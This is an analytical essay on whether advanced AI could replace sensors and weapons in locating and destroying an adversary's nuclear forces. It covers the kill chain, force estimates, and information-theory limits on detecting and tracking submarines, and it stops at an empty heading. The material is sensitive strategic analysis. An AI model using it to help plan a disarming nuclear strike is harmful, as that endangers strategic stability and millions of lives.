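# Can greater intelligence substitute for sensors, platforms and weapons in finding and destroying nuclear forces?

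## Hidden nuclear forces and the steps needed to destroy them

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, some 4,012 of them deployed with missiles and aircraft. The states with the largest arsenals spread them over several kinds of launcher, so that an enemy who can destroy one kind still has to deal with the others.

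A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A state that could absorb such an attack and still retaliate has a second-strike capability, and an enemy who knows this has little to gain from striking first. Much of that capability depends on weapons that an attacker cannot find. Advances in artificial intelligence raise the question of whether far better analysis and planning could expose those weapons, even if the attacker's satellites, ships and missiles stayed much as they are.

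### What protects each kind of force

A silo is a vertical concrete shaft with a heavy lid, and it holds one long-range missile. It is hardened, so a nuclear warhead has to burst close by to destroy the missile inside. Silos have almost no concealment, because they never move and take years to build in plain view of satellites. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, Nuclear Notebook, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026) lists 320 new silos, roughly three kilometres apart, in three desert fields in China. At that spacing an attacker has to plan on using at least one warhead for each silo, including the empty ones. Russia and the United States also have early-warning systems that would let them launch silo missiles before the attacking warheads landed.

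Bombers are not hardened against attack, nor are they hidden at their home bases. They survive by taking off in time or by being at an airfield the attacker did not expect. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones attacked five Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 and that satellite images showed seven destroyed Tu-95 bombers. Russia has since gathered most of its Tu-95s at a base in the Far East and scattered its other strategic bombers. American crews practise moving between small, widely separated airfields, some of them in Canada. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as giving an attacker more places to hit, but adds that enough long-range weapons could cover several airfields at once.

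A mobile launcher, also called a transporter erector launcher (TEL), is a large truck that carries a ballistic missile, raises it upright and fires it. The truck is fragile, and when it is parked in its garrison, at a location rivals know, it is an easier target than a silo. Once it drives into forest or hills, its safety depends on the attacker not knowing where it went. Russia has given at least five of its mobile-missile divisions a laser system, Peresvet, to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues think one of its jobs may be to blind spy satellites. China gives its launchers some physical protection by keeping them in tunnels. In their survey of Chinese forces, Kristensen and colleagues argue that these tunnels are dispersed over such large mountain areas that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles. Their judgement is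 based on the means of finding and hitting launchers that exist today.

The ballistic missile submarine (SSBN), a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles, relies on concealment more than any other launcher. Its reactor lets it stay underwater for months, and seawater blocks light and radar within a short distance, so navies search for it mainly by sound. A torpedo that reaches it can sink it. Longer-range missiles help it survive by letting it fire from more of the ocean or from waters closer to home. China's older submarine missile flies about 7,200 kilometres. The newer one flies roughly 10,000, enough to reach the north-western continental United States from northern Chinese waters. With enough range, a navy can keep its boats in a bastion, a sea area near home that it defends against enemy hunters. Kristensen and colleagues expect China to do this in wartime,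 in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea, because its present submarines are noisy.

### How many there are, and how many are hidden

The table combines the American and bomber figures from the surveys above with two force tables by Kristensen and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). All the Russian and Chinese figures are estimates by outside analysts.

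| | Silos | Nuclear-capable bombers | Missile submarines | Mobile launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 450, with 400 missiles | 65 | 14 | None |
| Russia | 126 missiles | 60 | 13 | 198, all intercontinental |
| China | 343, many perhaps empty | 20 | 6 | 132 intercontinental, about 300 intermediate-range |

About a third of China's 300 intermediate-range launchers probably have a nuclear role. The rest carry conventional missiles, but an attacker looking for the nuclear ones would have to sort through them all.

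A submarine is hidden only while it is at sea. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on strategic nuclear forces counts 12 of the 14 American ballistic missile submarines as operational when two are in overhaul, with 20 missiles on each. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* reports that the navy had 220 submarine missiles deployed, according to the last data Washington released under New START, the arms treaty with Russia that expired in February 2026. That number would fill eleven boats, but some loaded boats are in port between patrols, and outside estimates usually put eight to ten at sea at a time. American submarines carry roughly 970 of the country's 1,770 deployed warheads.

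Kristensen and colleagues estimate that two of Russia's 13 boats are typically in maintenance or overhaul, so they assume that Russia has submarine warheads for only eleven. Russia does not regularly publish how many of the eleven are on patrol, or how many of its 198 mobile launchers are away from their garrisons on an ordinary day.

China's six missile submarines began what the Pentagon calls "near-continuous" patrols in 2021. Kristensen and colleagues take the phrase to mean that a submarine goes out intermittently, and the satellite record supports them. Commercial images from 8 March 2026 showed four of the submarines at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard, so none was hidden that day. China also stores most of its warheads apart from the missiles. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that 34 were on launchers in January 2026.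 No reliable public count exists of how many Chinese mobile launchers are out at a given time.

These are daily averages from peacetime, and an attacker who waited for a crisis would probably face more hidden targets than they suggest. Kristensen and colleagues think that a nuclear attack on China would most likely follow a period of rising tension, perhaps a conventional war, with time for crews to fit warheads to missiles. Submarines would also have time to sail, and trucks to leave their garrisons.

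### From detection to destruction

To destroy a hidden launcher, an attacker has to detect, locate, identify and track it, deliver a weapon to it, and then confirm that the weapon worked. Armed forces call such a sequence a kill chain. Each step needs equipment and a person or program to decide what the equipment has picked up and what to do next.

A sensor detects a target when some physical trace of it, its signature, reaches the sensor and stands out from the background. An attacker usually detects a submarine by its sound, using underwater microphones on the seabed, towed behind ships or in buoys dropped by aircraft. To detect a truck, the attacker mostly needs satellites with cameras or imaging radar, plus aircraft wherever they can fly safely. The attacker must also judge where to point a limited number of sensors and how faint a trace to take seriously. An analyst who acts on every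 faint trace will miss few targets but raise many false alarms.

A detection may give only a direction. One line of underwater microphones can show that a noise comes from the north-east, but not whether its source is 20 or 200 kilometres away. To locate the source, the attacker needs a second sensor elsewhere, or a series of bearings as the target moves, and then a calculation that accounts for how seawater bends sound. The accuracy required depends on the weapon. A nuclear warhead of a few hundred kilotons can wreck a truck from a few kilometres away, whereas a conventional bomb has to land within metres.

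Identification means telling a missile launcher from a fuel lorry, a decoy or a logging truck, or a missile submarine from an attack submarine. It requires sensors sharp enough to show the difference and an analyst who can recognise it. Experts can fail at this even with stationary objects. A satellite image from March 2026 showed a launcher at a Chinese missile base near Chifeng, but Kristensen and colleagues could not tell which of two missile types it belonged to. They had similar difficulty with China's new silos, more than 100 of which the Pentagon said in 2025 had probably been loaded. The researchers found no sign of widespread loading in images from several satellite companies, but concluded that it might have happened without a commercial satellite recording it. If so, more skilled analysis of the same images would not have revealed it.

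The attacker then has to track the target, keeping its position current until the weapon arrives. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, by which time a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away. On land, tracking requires sensors that watch continuously or return often, and how often satellites can look again depends on their orbits and number. At sea, it may require a ship or submarine that stays behind the target for days. The reasoning involved in tracking consists of predicting where a crew will go next and working out whether a launcher photographed at noon is the same one photographed at nine o'clock.

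Delivery requires enough missiles, aircraft or torpedoes, and they must be close enough and fast enough. Some targets are out of range for some weapons. American conventional cruise missiles, for example, cannot reach China's three new silo fields. Planners must also assign weapons to targets and time their arrivals so that the first explosions do not prompt the remaining launcher crews to act. The margin can be a few minutes. Kristensen and colleagues describe a Chinese exercise in November 2021 in which the directors told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would kill it in five minutes. The standard response was to drive away, but the commander ordered an immediate launch from the battalion's current position. The published account does not make clear whether the unit's role was nuclear.

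Confirming that a target has been destroyed requires another look at it, with sensors that still work and have a clear view. This was easy after the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 because the burnt-out bombers lay in the open. But a submarine that sinks in deep water may leave only a noise and some debris, and a burning shape under trees may have been a decoy. The attacker has to decide whether the evidence is good enough or whether to use another weapon.

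### The arithmetic of the chain

The first five steps form a chain, because a failure at any one of them saves the target. Suppose that each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%. Against Russia's 198 mobile launchers, an attacker with those odds would on average leave 81 intact. A disarming strike, one meant to take away the opponent's ability to retaliate, must get nearly everything.

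Improving only one step does not bring the attacker much closer to destroying every launcher. If tracking became perfect while the other four steps stayed at 90%, the total would rise only to 66%. With all five steps at 99%, the total reaches 95%, and about ten of the 198 launchers would still survive. A single poor step also limits the total, since an attacker who can track only one target in five will destroy at most one in five, however good the other steps are.

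Confirmation affects the calculation differently from the other steps, because it only shows the attacker which targets need a second attempt. If confirmation is perfect and the attacker has time to repeat the whole chain at the same odds, the 59% rises to 83%, provided the surviving launchers do not fire in the meantime.

These figures are averages, and a real attack could turn out much better or worse because successes and failures tend to come in groups. A week of bad weather or a change in radio procedure could hide a large part of a force, while a stolen patrol schedule could expose every submarine at once.

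Some analysts think sensors and weapons limit how well a country can find and destroy nuclear forces, while others think a sufficiently superior intelligence would find a way past that limit. The disagreement is hard to settle for the whole chain because each step combines equipment and judgement in different proportions. It is easier to take each step separately and ask whether better thinking can improve it with the same hardware.

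## What it would mean for intelligence to replace hardware

Substitution means getting the same military result with less hardware because the analysis or planning is better. Hardware includes weapons, sensors, and the satellites, ships and aircraft that carry the sensors. Suppose a navy with 50 patrol aircraft finds five submarines a month, and a better program for reading sonar recordings lets it find five with 30 aircraft. The program has substituted for 20 aircraft. If the navy instead keeps all 50 and finds eight submarines a month, the benefit is equivalent, because without the program it would have needed more than 50 aircraft to find eight.

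How far intelligence can replace hardware depends on how analysis and sensing combine. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the quantity of output for given quantities of inputs.

### Three ways analysis and sensing could combine

Imagine 100 hidden launchers and an attacker with 25 units of sensing (S) and 25 units of analysis (A), in units chosen so that together they find 25 launchers. In the strictest case, each launcher found takes one unit of both:

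launchers found = the lesser of S and A

If the attacker quadruples analysis to 100 units, the result is still 25, because the sensors have picked up only 25 launchers and the extra analysts have nothing to work on. An attacker with a backlog of unread data gains more from better analysis. With 60 units of sensing and 25 of analysis, better analysis can raise the total from 25 to 60, but no further.

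In a more generous case the two inputs trade off smoothly:

launchers found = √(S × A)

Now 100 units of analysis with the original 25 of sensing find √(100 × 25) = 50 launchers, and 400 units find all 100. The attacker could also quadruple analysis, scrap three-quarters of the sensors and still find 25. Each extra unit of analysis helps, but less than the one before. The 26th adds about half a launcher and the 400th about an eighth.

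Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use a formula that contains both cases. They wrote it for the whole economy, with a physical input P and an intelligence input I:

output = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ sets how much the physical input matters, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and output levels off however much intelligence is added. When ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, and output keeps growing. With equal weights, the "lesser of the two" rule is the limit as ρ approaches minus infinity, and the square-root rule is the limit as ρ approaches zero. The table adds a case between these two and keeps sensing at 25 throughout.

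| Units of analysis | Lesser of the two | Complements (ρ = −1) | Smooth trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| 400 | 25 | 47 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 25 | 50 | 100 |

In the middle column, analysis does substitute for sensors, and unlimited analysis doubles the number of launchers found. But half the force still survives, so for a disarming strike, the point at which the gains stop matters more than whether there are any.

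Kording and Marinescu think that intelligence and physical inputs are complements, because intelligence can at best bring a machine up to its physical limits. Their baseline value for ρ comes from studies of manufacturing, and part of their evidence is the small time savings that American workers reported from AI in late 2024. Neither is much of a guide to hunting submarines with far more capable AI. The formula is still useful because it narrows the disagreement about outcomes to the question of how replaceable the hardware is.

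Analysis also has no natural unit, so "sixteen times better" can be hard to interpret. One workable measure is the share of recorded traces that a program correctly recognises. If a program already recognises 90% of them, improving it can find at most a ninth more launchers, unless somebody records more traces or notices a kind that nobody was counting.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

An input's marginal return is the gain from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay fixed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He observes that an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking how much being smarter would help with any given task, and over what period.

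Amodei lists five things that can limit even a very intelligent system, and all of them apply to a hunt for nuclear forces. The first is the speed of the outside world. A patrol aircraft needs hours to reach a distant search area, however good its orders are. The second is missing data. The third is that some systems are chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially and a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. This could matter for predicting the shifting layers of water that bend sound. The fourth is human constraints, by which Amodei means laws, habits and governments. For a nuclear attack, a head of government would also have to believe the analysis. The fifth is physical law, the only limit he treats as absolute.

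The other limits can ease with time, because an intelligent system can help build the instruments that supply missing data. Amodei pictures AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory work and invents new methods of measurement. He objects to the common view that it can only analyse what biologists give it. In his account, the returns to intelligence therefore depend heavily on which jobs the system does.

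### Six routes

An attacker's AI could do at least six different jobs, which differ in how much hardware they still require.

Greater intelligence could extract more from existing data. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it in a March 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can process. It could train recognition programs on the many pictures of launchers that China has paraded through Beijing. This requires no new sensors, but the gain ends once the programs have found everything that can be identified in the data.

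Greater intelligence could choose better where to look. If good predictions halve the area worth searching, half as many aircraft can search it in the same time. Winter-Levy suggests AI might shrink the search area for mobile launchers by orders of magnitude, along with the area an attacker would have to bombard.

Greater intelligence could find new signatures that nobody had known to look for or been able to pick out. For example, a submerged submarine may leave a very faint pattern on the sea surface that radar satellites might detect. If satellites already in orbit record such a pattern, discovering it would save a great deal of hardware. Otherwise, someone would still have to build and deploy a new instrument to detect it.

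Obtaining secrets from people and networks exploits what the hiding side knows about itself. An intruder who reads a navy's patrol orders may need far fewer sensors to find its submarines. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. They allow that the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed.

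Soldiers call the skilful use of forces "force employment". It includes the tactics, doctrine and coordination that determine what a given number of ships or missiles achieves. Winter-Levy gives the example of a cyberattack that delays the defender's response, which would give the attacker's existing ships and aircraft more time to find whatever was still hidden.

The sixth job is designing and building hardware more cheaply, which adds hardware rather than replacing it. Govind Pimpale bases much of *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* on this route, arguing that AI could make known but unaffordable technologies cheap. If an attacker succeeded this way, it would show that sensors and weapons had been the limiting factor and that AI could ease that limit.

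The distinction also affects how much warning the defender gets. Winter-Levy notes that a rival might never learn that American programs had become better at analyzing data the United States already collects. But it would probably notice large numbers of new sensors in the ocean and have time to react.

### The case that physical bottlenecks decide

The physical-bottleneck view holds that sensing and strike hardware, rather than cognition, limit what an attacker can do. As applied to a disarming strike, the argument has four premises:

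1. An attacker can find a hidden launcher only if usable information about it reaches a sensor or a spy.
2. Physics, distance and the number of sensors keep most of that information from arriving.
3. The attacker has to destroy nearly every launcher at about the same time.
4. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so no leader can be confident that it will work.

The conclusion is that better analysis may expose more launchers without making a disarming strike reliable.

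Goldstein and Salib argue that physics limits how much a listener can learn from engine noise after it has passed through churning seawater. Winter-Levy writes that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect, even from another submarine, that they sometimes collide underwater. Covering the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, since most have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Some fixed sensors would have to be placed in waters where the defender could sabotage them.

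Whether a strike must be almost completely successful depends on how much damage a government will accept, which is a political question, not one about the physics of sonar. Winter-Levy argues that one surviving submarine could do enough damage to make victory meaningless, but he acknowledges that nuclear strategists seriously disagree about this. One school, whose approach has long been American policy, sees value in an imperfect strike because it thinks losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. By that standard, AI that found 90% of an opponent's launchers would matter a great deal.

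Lalwani illustrates the problem of confidence with an imagined adviser who tells the president that an AI system knows, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to stake the country on that claim without a trial run. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adding that the task is extremely complex and that the defender can respond in many ways, including with decoys. An attacker could test parts of the system, for instance by trying to find its own submarines, but success would not prove that it had found all the enemy's submarines.

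These writers are more cautious than the name of the view suggests. Goldstein and Salib say they are unsure, and they think underrating AI is a more common mistake than imagining it to be godlike. Lalwani says a very fast jump in AI ability could change the answer.

### The case that intelligence decides

On the intelligence-is-decisive view, sufficiently superior cognition finds a way past such limits. Its premises concern what people do not know:

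1. Today's limits apply to the methods that human researchers have found so far.
2. A far superior mind would find methods that those researchers cannot imagine.
3. A defender without comparable AI could not foresee those methods or counter them in time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, built the second premise into his definition of superintelligence. *The AI guys meet national security* quotes him describing systems whose creative behaviour people "couldn't even begin to understand". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), compares a conflict between a country with millions of genius-level AI systems and one without them to a war between humans and mice. He is not sure nuclear deterrence would hold against the first country, whose AI might devise ways to detect and strike submarines. He also expects it to develop strategies he has not thought of.

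Amodei names no method of finding submarines and accepts that there may be none. He argues that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence, which is a good reason for precaution but weak evidence that a disarming strike is possible. The comparison with mice also gives a reason for doubt. People easily outwit individual mice, but no large city has got rid of them all, and a disarming strike is more like extermination than winning a war.

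The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state with no AI base of its own will eventually lose the protection of its nuclear weapons, because the leading state would use AI to automate military research and might move decades ahead. But the essay considers it unlikely that finding and destroying the weapons would be enough on its own to defeat deterrence, partly because an attacker would have to use scarce warheads on large stretches of ocean. Its argument also relies on new sensors, missile defences, faster industrial growth and time. It argues that the United States would probably fail against China, which has its own AI industry, and that Russia will be more vulnerable in the long run. In this account, AI gives the leading state a decisive advantage, but mostly through building more hardware.

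### Where the two views part

The two sides disagree mainly over whether the known ways of finding a launcher are close to a complete list. Both accept that physical laws hold and that an attacker needs information from somewhere. Winter-Levy distinguishes between AI improving methods that states already use and AI inventing methods that nobody can anticipate. His detailed argument that submarines would remain hard to find deals with the first possibility. People who think intelligence is decisive rely mostly on the second, where evidence about present methods carries less weight. They expect AI to discover a better production function, beyond what better analysis can achieve along the known curve.

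The second possibility has some historical support. Amodei points to CRISPR, now a standard tool for editing genes. Biologists had known of it as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that they could repurpose it. They could have had the idea sooner from what they already knew, although they still needed experiments to turn it into a working tool.

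A more recent example comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

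The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens one argument for physical bottlenecks, that a better way to detect submarines does not exist because able people have looked for one for decades without success. A year before the proof, someone could have argued just as plausibly that proving the hypothesis was out of reach.

But the proof needed no measurements, because it followed from definitions and axioms that mathematicians already had. Only the reasoning was missing. A submarine's position may not follow from what the attacker already knows. Suppose a captain turns north or south at noon on a coin toss, and no sensor or message carries any trace of the choice. Both courses fit everything the attacker knows, so even a superior mind can do no better than give even odds. Amodei makes a similar point about particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose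 between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Checking the answer is also harder at sea. A computer can verify a proof, but a map of submarine positions has to be compared with the ocean, and it goes out of date within hours.

A closer comparison is AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and biologists can now often use its predictions instead of measuring a new structure. This substitution works because a protein's chemical sequence largely determines its shape. An AI could similarly find submarines if their movements left a regular trace in data that satellites and underwater microphones already collect. Without such a trace, the attacker would have to build new sensors or steal information about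 the submarines' locations.

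## How much information a fixed set of sensor data contains

The captain's coin toss is an extreme case because the attacker's data contain no information about the turn. Most recordings contain some information about the target, mixed with noise. Information theory, the branch of probability that measures how much one thing reveals about another, sets an upper limit on what any analyst can learn about the target from a recording.

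### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a submarine is equally likely to be in any of 100,000 patches of ocean. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. When all possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is the base-2 logarithm of their number (Chodrow 2017, *Divergence, Entropy, Information*). Here that is log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. If a sonar recording narrows the search to 1,000 equally likely patches, about 10.0 bits remain, so the recording has supplied about 6.6 bits. Averaging this reduction over all the recordings the sensor might make gives the mutual information between the submarine's position X and the recording Y, written I(X; Y).

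Now let Z be anything that a program computes from the recording alone, such as a cleaned-up version, a map or a one-word report. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The program's output adds no information to the recording, because anyone with the recording could run the program again, so the two together contain exactly I(X; Y) of information about X. They also contain at least as much as the output alone, because an analyst with both could ignore the recording. The output of any program, including one not yet written, therefore contains at most I(X; Y).

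*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) summarizes the result as "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it." Processing can create new information, but not about the target. A program that sharpens a blurred satellite picture may add eight wheels and a missile tube to a truck. If the blur had erased those details, the program based them on other pictures, and the real truck could be carrying logs instead of a missile.

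Faster computing does not add information to a fixed set of sensor data. Sonar analysts use the Fourier transform to split a recording into its component frequencies, and the standard method needs about N log N operations for N samples. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm, though Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls it faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense". Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that in November the company proved that the minimum is about N√(log N) operations in the usual theoretical model. For a million samples, that is four or five times fewer than the standard method needs, ignoring overheads. A navy might get the same list of frequencies sooner or clear a backlog of recordings.

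### Missed targets and false alarms

A detector has to turn a recording into a yes or a no, and it can go wrong by missing a real target or by raising a false alarm. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule is best. For each recording, compute the likelihood ratio:

L = (probability of this recording if a target is present) ÷ (probability of it if there is none)

The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of the sensor data if a target is present divided by the probability of the same data if no target is present. If a detector reports a target whenever L is above some threshold, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate finds more targets, including any rule a superintelligence might devise. But an analyst must know both probabilities to calculate L, which requires knowing how the target and the empty sea sound. Real detectors use approximations, and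 a better approximation can find more targets in the same data.

The detection threshold sets the balance between missed targets and false alarms, which matters a great deal when targets are rare. Stefanick's study of whether missile submarines can survive, *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), notes that searching a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a target is present, nearly all of them about empty water.

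Suppose ten submarines are spread across 100,000 cells of ocean, with no more than one in each cell. A detector that catches 90% of submarines and raises a false alarm in one empty cell per thousand will find nine submarines and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its contacts will be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 leaves about one false contact, but the effect on detection depends on how the navy reduces the rate.

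| | Submarines found | False contacts | Share of contacts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm per 1,000 empty cells | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| One per 100,000, with better data or a better detector | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| One per 100,000, with a stricter threshold only | 5.4 | 1 | 84% |

The last row assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the detector was already the best possible. Under those assumptions, if the navy is stricter, it finds almost four fewer of the nine submarines. To keep finding nine, it would need about 61% more independent data from each cell. If the original detector was poor, however, a better program could move the navy from the first row to the second without new equipment.

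A second look can also remove most of the false alarms. If an independent sensor with the same error rates checks all 109 contacts, about eight real ones and an average of 0.1 false ones remain. The check covers 109 cells instead of 100,000, but a sensor has to reach each one before the submarine leaves. Stefanick's rule of thumb is that false alarms hardly slow the search if the number per hour, multiplied by the hours needed to investigate each one, is far below one. If the navy scans the whole area once a day and a single aircraft needs an hour per contact, one false alarm per thousand cells gives a product of about 4, and the aircraft cannot keep up. At one per 100,000 cells, the product is 0.04.

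### How precisely data can fix a position

The Cramér–Rao bound does for location what Neyman and Pearson's rule does for detection. For any estimate that is not systematically off to one side,

variance of the estimate ≥ 1/J.

J is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of getting this recording changes with the assumed position. If the recording would look much the same with the submarine a kilometre further east, J is small and no method can locate the submarine to within 100 metres.

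Suppose a microphone array measures the direction of a sound with a typical error of one degree. At 50 kilometres, that is a sideways error of about 870 metres. With n independent measurements, the smallest possible error shrinks by a factor of √n, so each tenfold improvement needs a hundred times as much data. The smallest possible error is about 87 metres after 100 measurements and 9 metres after 10,000.

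Errors in real measurements are seldom independent. If a layer of warm water bends every sound by half a degree, all 10,000 bearings share that error and the estimated position stays more than 400 metres off. An analyst who knew the water temperature could correct for it, so a better model of the ocean would substitute for more microphones. Distance is harder to determine, and Stefanick points out that bearings from one fixed listening post are generally not enough to work out a track.

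### When false alarms swamp a track

Stefanick argues that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail "even with unlimited computing resources". If so, this strongly supports the physical-bottleneck view.

The trouble starts in the gap between looks. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of radius 10 kilometres after one hour, and of radius 100 kilometres after ten. The tracker has to decide which of the new reports inside that circle, if any, is the submarine. *From Target Tracking to Targeting Track* (2021) gives a formula for the chance that none of r randomly scattered false alarms lands in a circle of radius d, when the whole region has area S:

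(1 − πd²/S)^r

Stefanick estimates that the waters where Russian missile submarines probably patrol cover about 3 million square kilometres. If 100 false alarms are spread over that area, the one-hour circle has a 99% chance of containing none of them, but the ten-hour circle has only a 35% chance. If there is just one false alarm in the whole area, the ten-hour circle has a 99% chance of not containing it.

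Choosing the wrong detection makes the next choice harder. A tracker that accounts for its uncertainty must then search a wider area, which contains more false alarms and so adds to the uncertainty. If the false alarms are dense enough, each new scan adds more uncertainty than the one true detection can remove, and the estimate never settles. False alarms can also line up by chance. *A linear algorithm for multi-target tracking in the context of possibility theory* (2018) simulated an object moving along a 20-metre line, with an average of ten false detections at each step. Some of these were likely to form a believable path for at least a few steps.

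More computing solves only part of this problem. Each report could belong to the target or be false, so the number of possible histories multiplies with every look. The formula in *Adaptive mixture approximation for target tracking in clutter* (2022) gives about 26 billion possible histories for a single target after ten looks with ten reports each. Practical trackers discard most of them, sometimes including the right one. A bigger computer could keep them all but could not tell apart two histories that fit the data equally well.

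Stefanick's claim rests on a short paper by Barry Belkin, Gail Schweiter and Roberta Wenocur in the Naval Air Development Center's *1988 Tri-Service Data Fusion Symposium* (1988). They are more cautious than he is. They agree that tracking eventually breaks down as false alarms multiply, but their evidence for a sharp threshold comes from a textbook analysis of one simple kind of tracker, which discards information by blending all the reports from a look into a single weighted average. That tracker has a clear boundary between settling down and failing to, and the boundary does not depend on computing power. For trackers that follow many histories at once, they write that the threshold is hard to test, because an apparent failure may only mean that the program discarded histories too readily.

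Stefanick rightly lists the density of false alarms among the things a tracking algorithm cannot control. But the false alarms come from a detector, which is also a program, and a better detector working on the same raw recordings could bring the density back below the threshold. The raw data therefore set the fixed limit, and a tracker may fail long before reaching it.

### What current methods leave in the data

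The best reply to the argument from information theory is that the data-processing inequality limits what the data contain, and current methods may extract only a small part of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this distinction precise. An intercepted message in cipher contains the enemy's plans, which an analyst with unlimited computing could read, but it is useless to an analyst who cannot break the cipher. The paper argues that when computing is limited, computation can "create usable information", and the data-processing inequality no longer holds for usable information.

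The ocean scrambles sound by sending it along many paths, much as a cipher scrambles a message, and a good enough model of the water could partly unscramble it. But the ocean also absorbs sound and adds noise of its own, and no model can undo those effects.

Navies also deliberately discard some sensor data. Many systems decide at each sensor whether a target is present and send on only a short contact report. Stefanick explains that this cuts the communications load by orders of magnitude but loses some information. A faint signal that stays below the detection threshold at every sensor is lost, even if ten sensors recorded it. "Track-before-detect" methods, which combine the raw data before deciding whether a target is present, handle weak signals better and produce fewer false tracks. However, they need far more communication capacity, which underwater depends on hardware.

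Data can contain much more information than people think. In May 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tested whether o3, an OpenAI model, could identify where photographs were taken, and published the results in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* on Astral Codex Ten. He chose pictures that seemed to contain no clues to their location, removed the location metadata and flipped each image left to right. o3's estimate was about 110 miles off for a photograph of a flat, empty plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico. For a photograph of bare rocks and a made-up flag in Nepal, its estimate was within 8 kilometres of the correct location.

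It did much worse on other pictures. It guessed that a close-up of a Michigan lawn was taken in the Pacific Northwest, and that a picture of a Californian dormitory room was taken in Ohio. Given the wider photograph of the house from which the lawn was cropped, it guessed Minnesota. By the data-processing inequality, the crop could not have contained more information about the location than the full photograph.

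Other tests were mixed too. Willison (2025) reports that o3 narrowly beat a master-level player of the photo-guessing game GeoGuessr over five rounds, although the human was closer in three of them. Wagen (2025), in *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?*, found that o3 could almost always estimate latitude to within a few degrees, which he had not thought possible. One reader in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* tried five photographs, and o3 got one exactly right and placed another on the wrong continent. These results are a lower bound on what a model can infer from such pictures, since o3 dates from April 2025 and later models may do better.

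Alexander first wondered whether people watching o3 were like a chimpanzee seeing a helicopter, which is outside its idea of what is possible. He was somewhat reassured in the end, because o3 seemed to use cues that people understand, such as plants, rock and the colour of the sky. The tests are good evidence that people can't reliably tell when a picture contains no useful information. They are weaker evidence about submarines, because a daylight photograph has very little noise, the internet holds a vast number of labelled examples to learn from, and nobody had disguised the plain in New Mexico. A navy has few recordings of the newest enemy submarines, whose builders have spent decades removing the cues that would reveal them.

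### Prior knowledge and many weak sources

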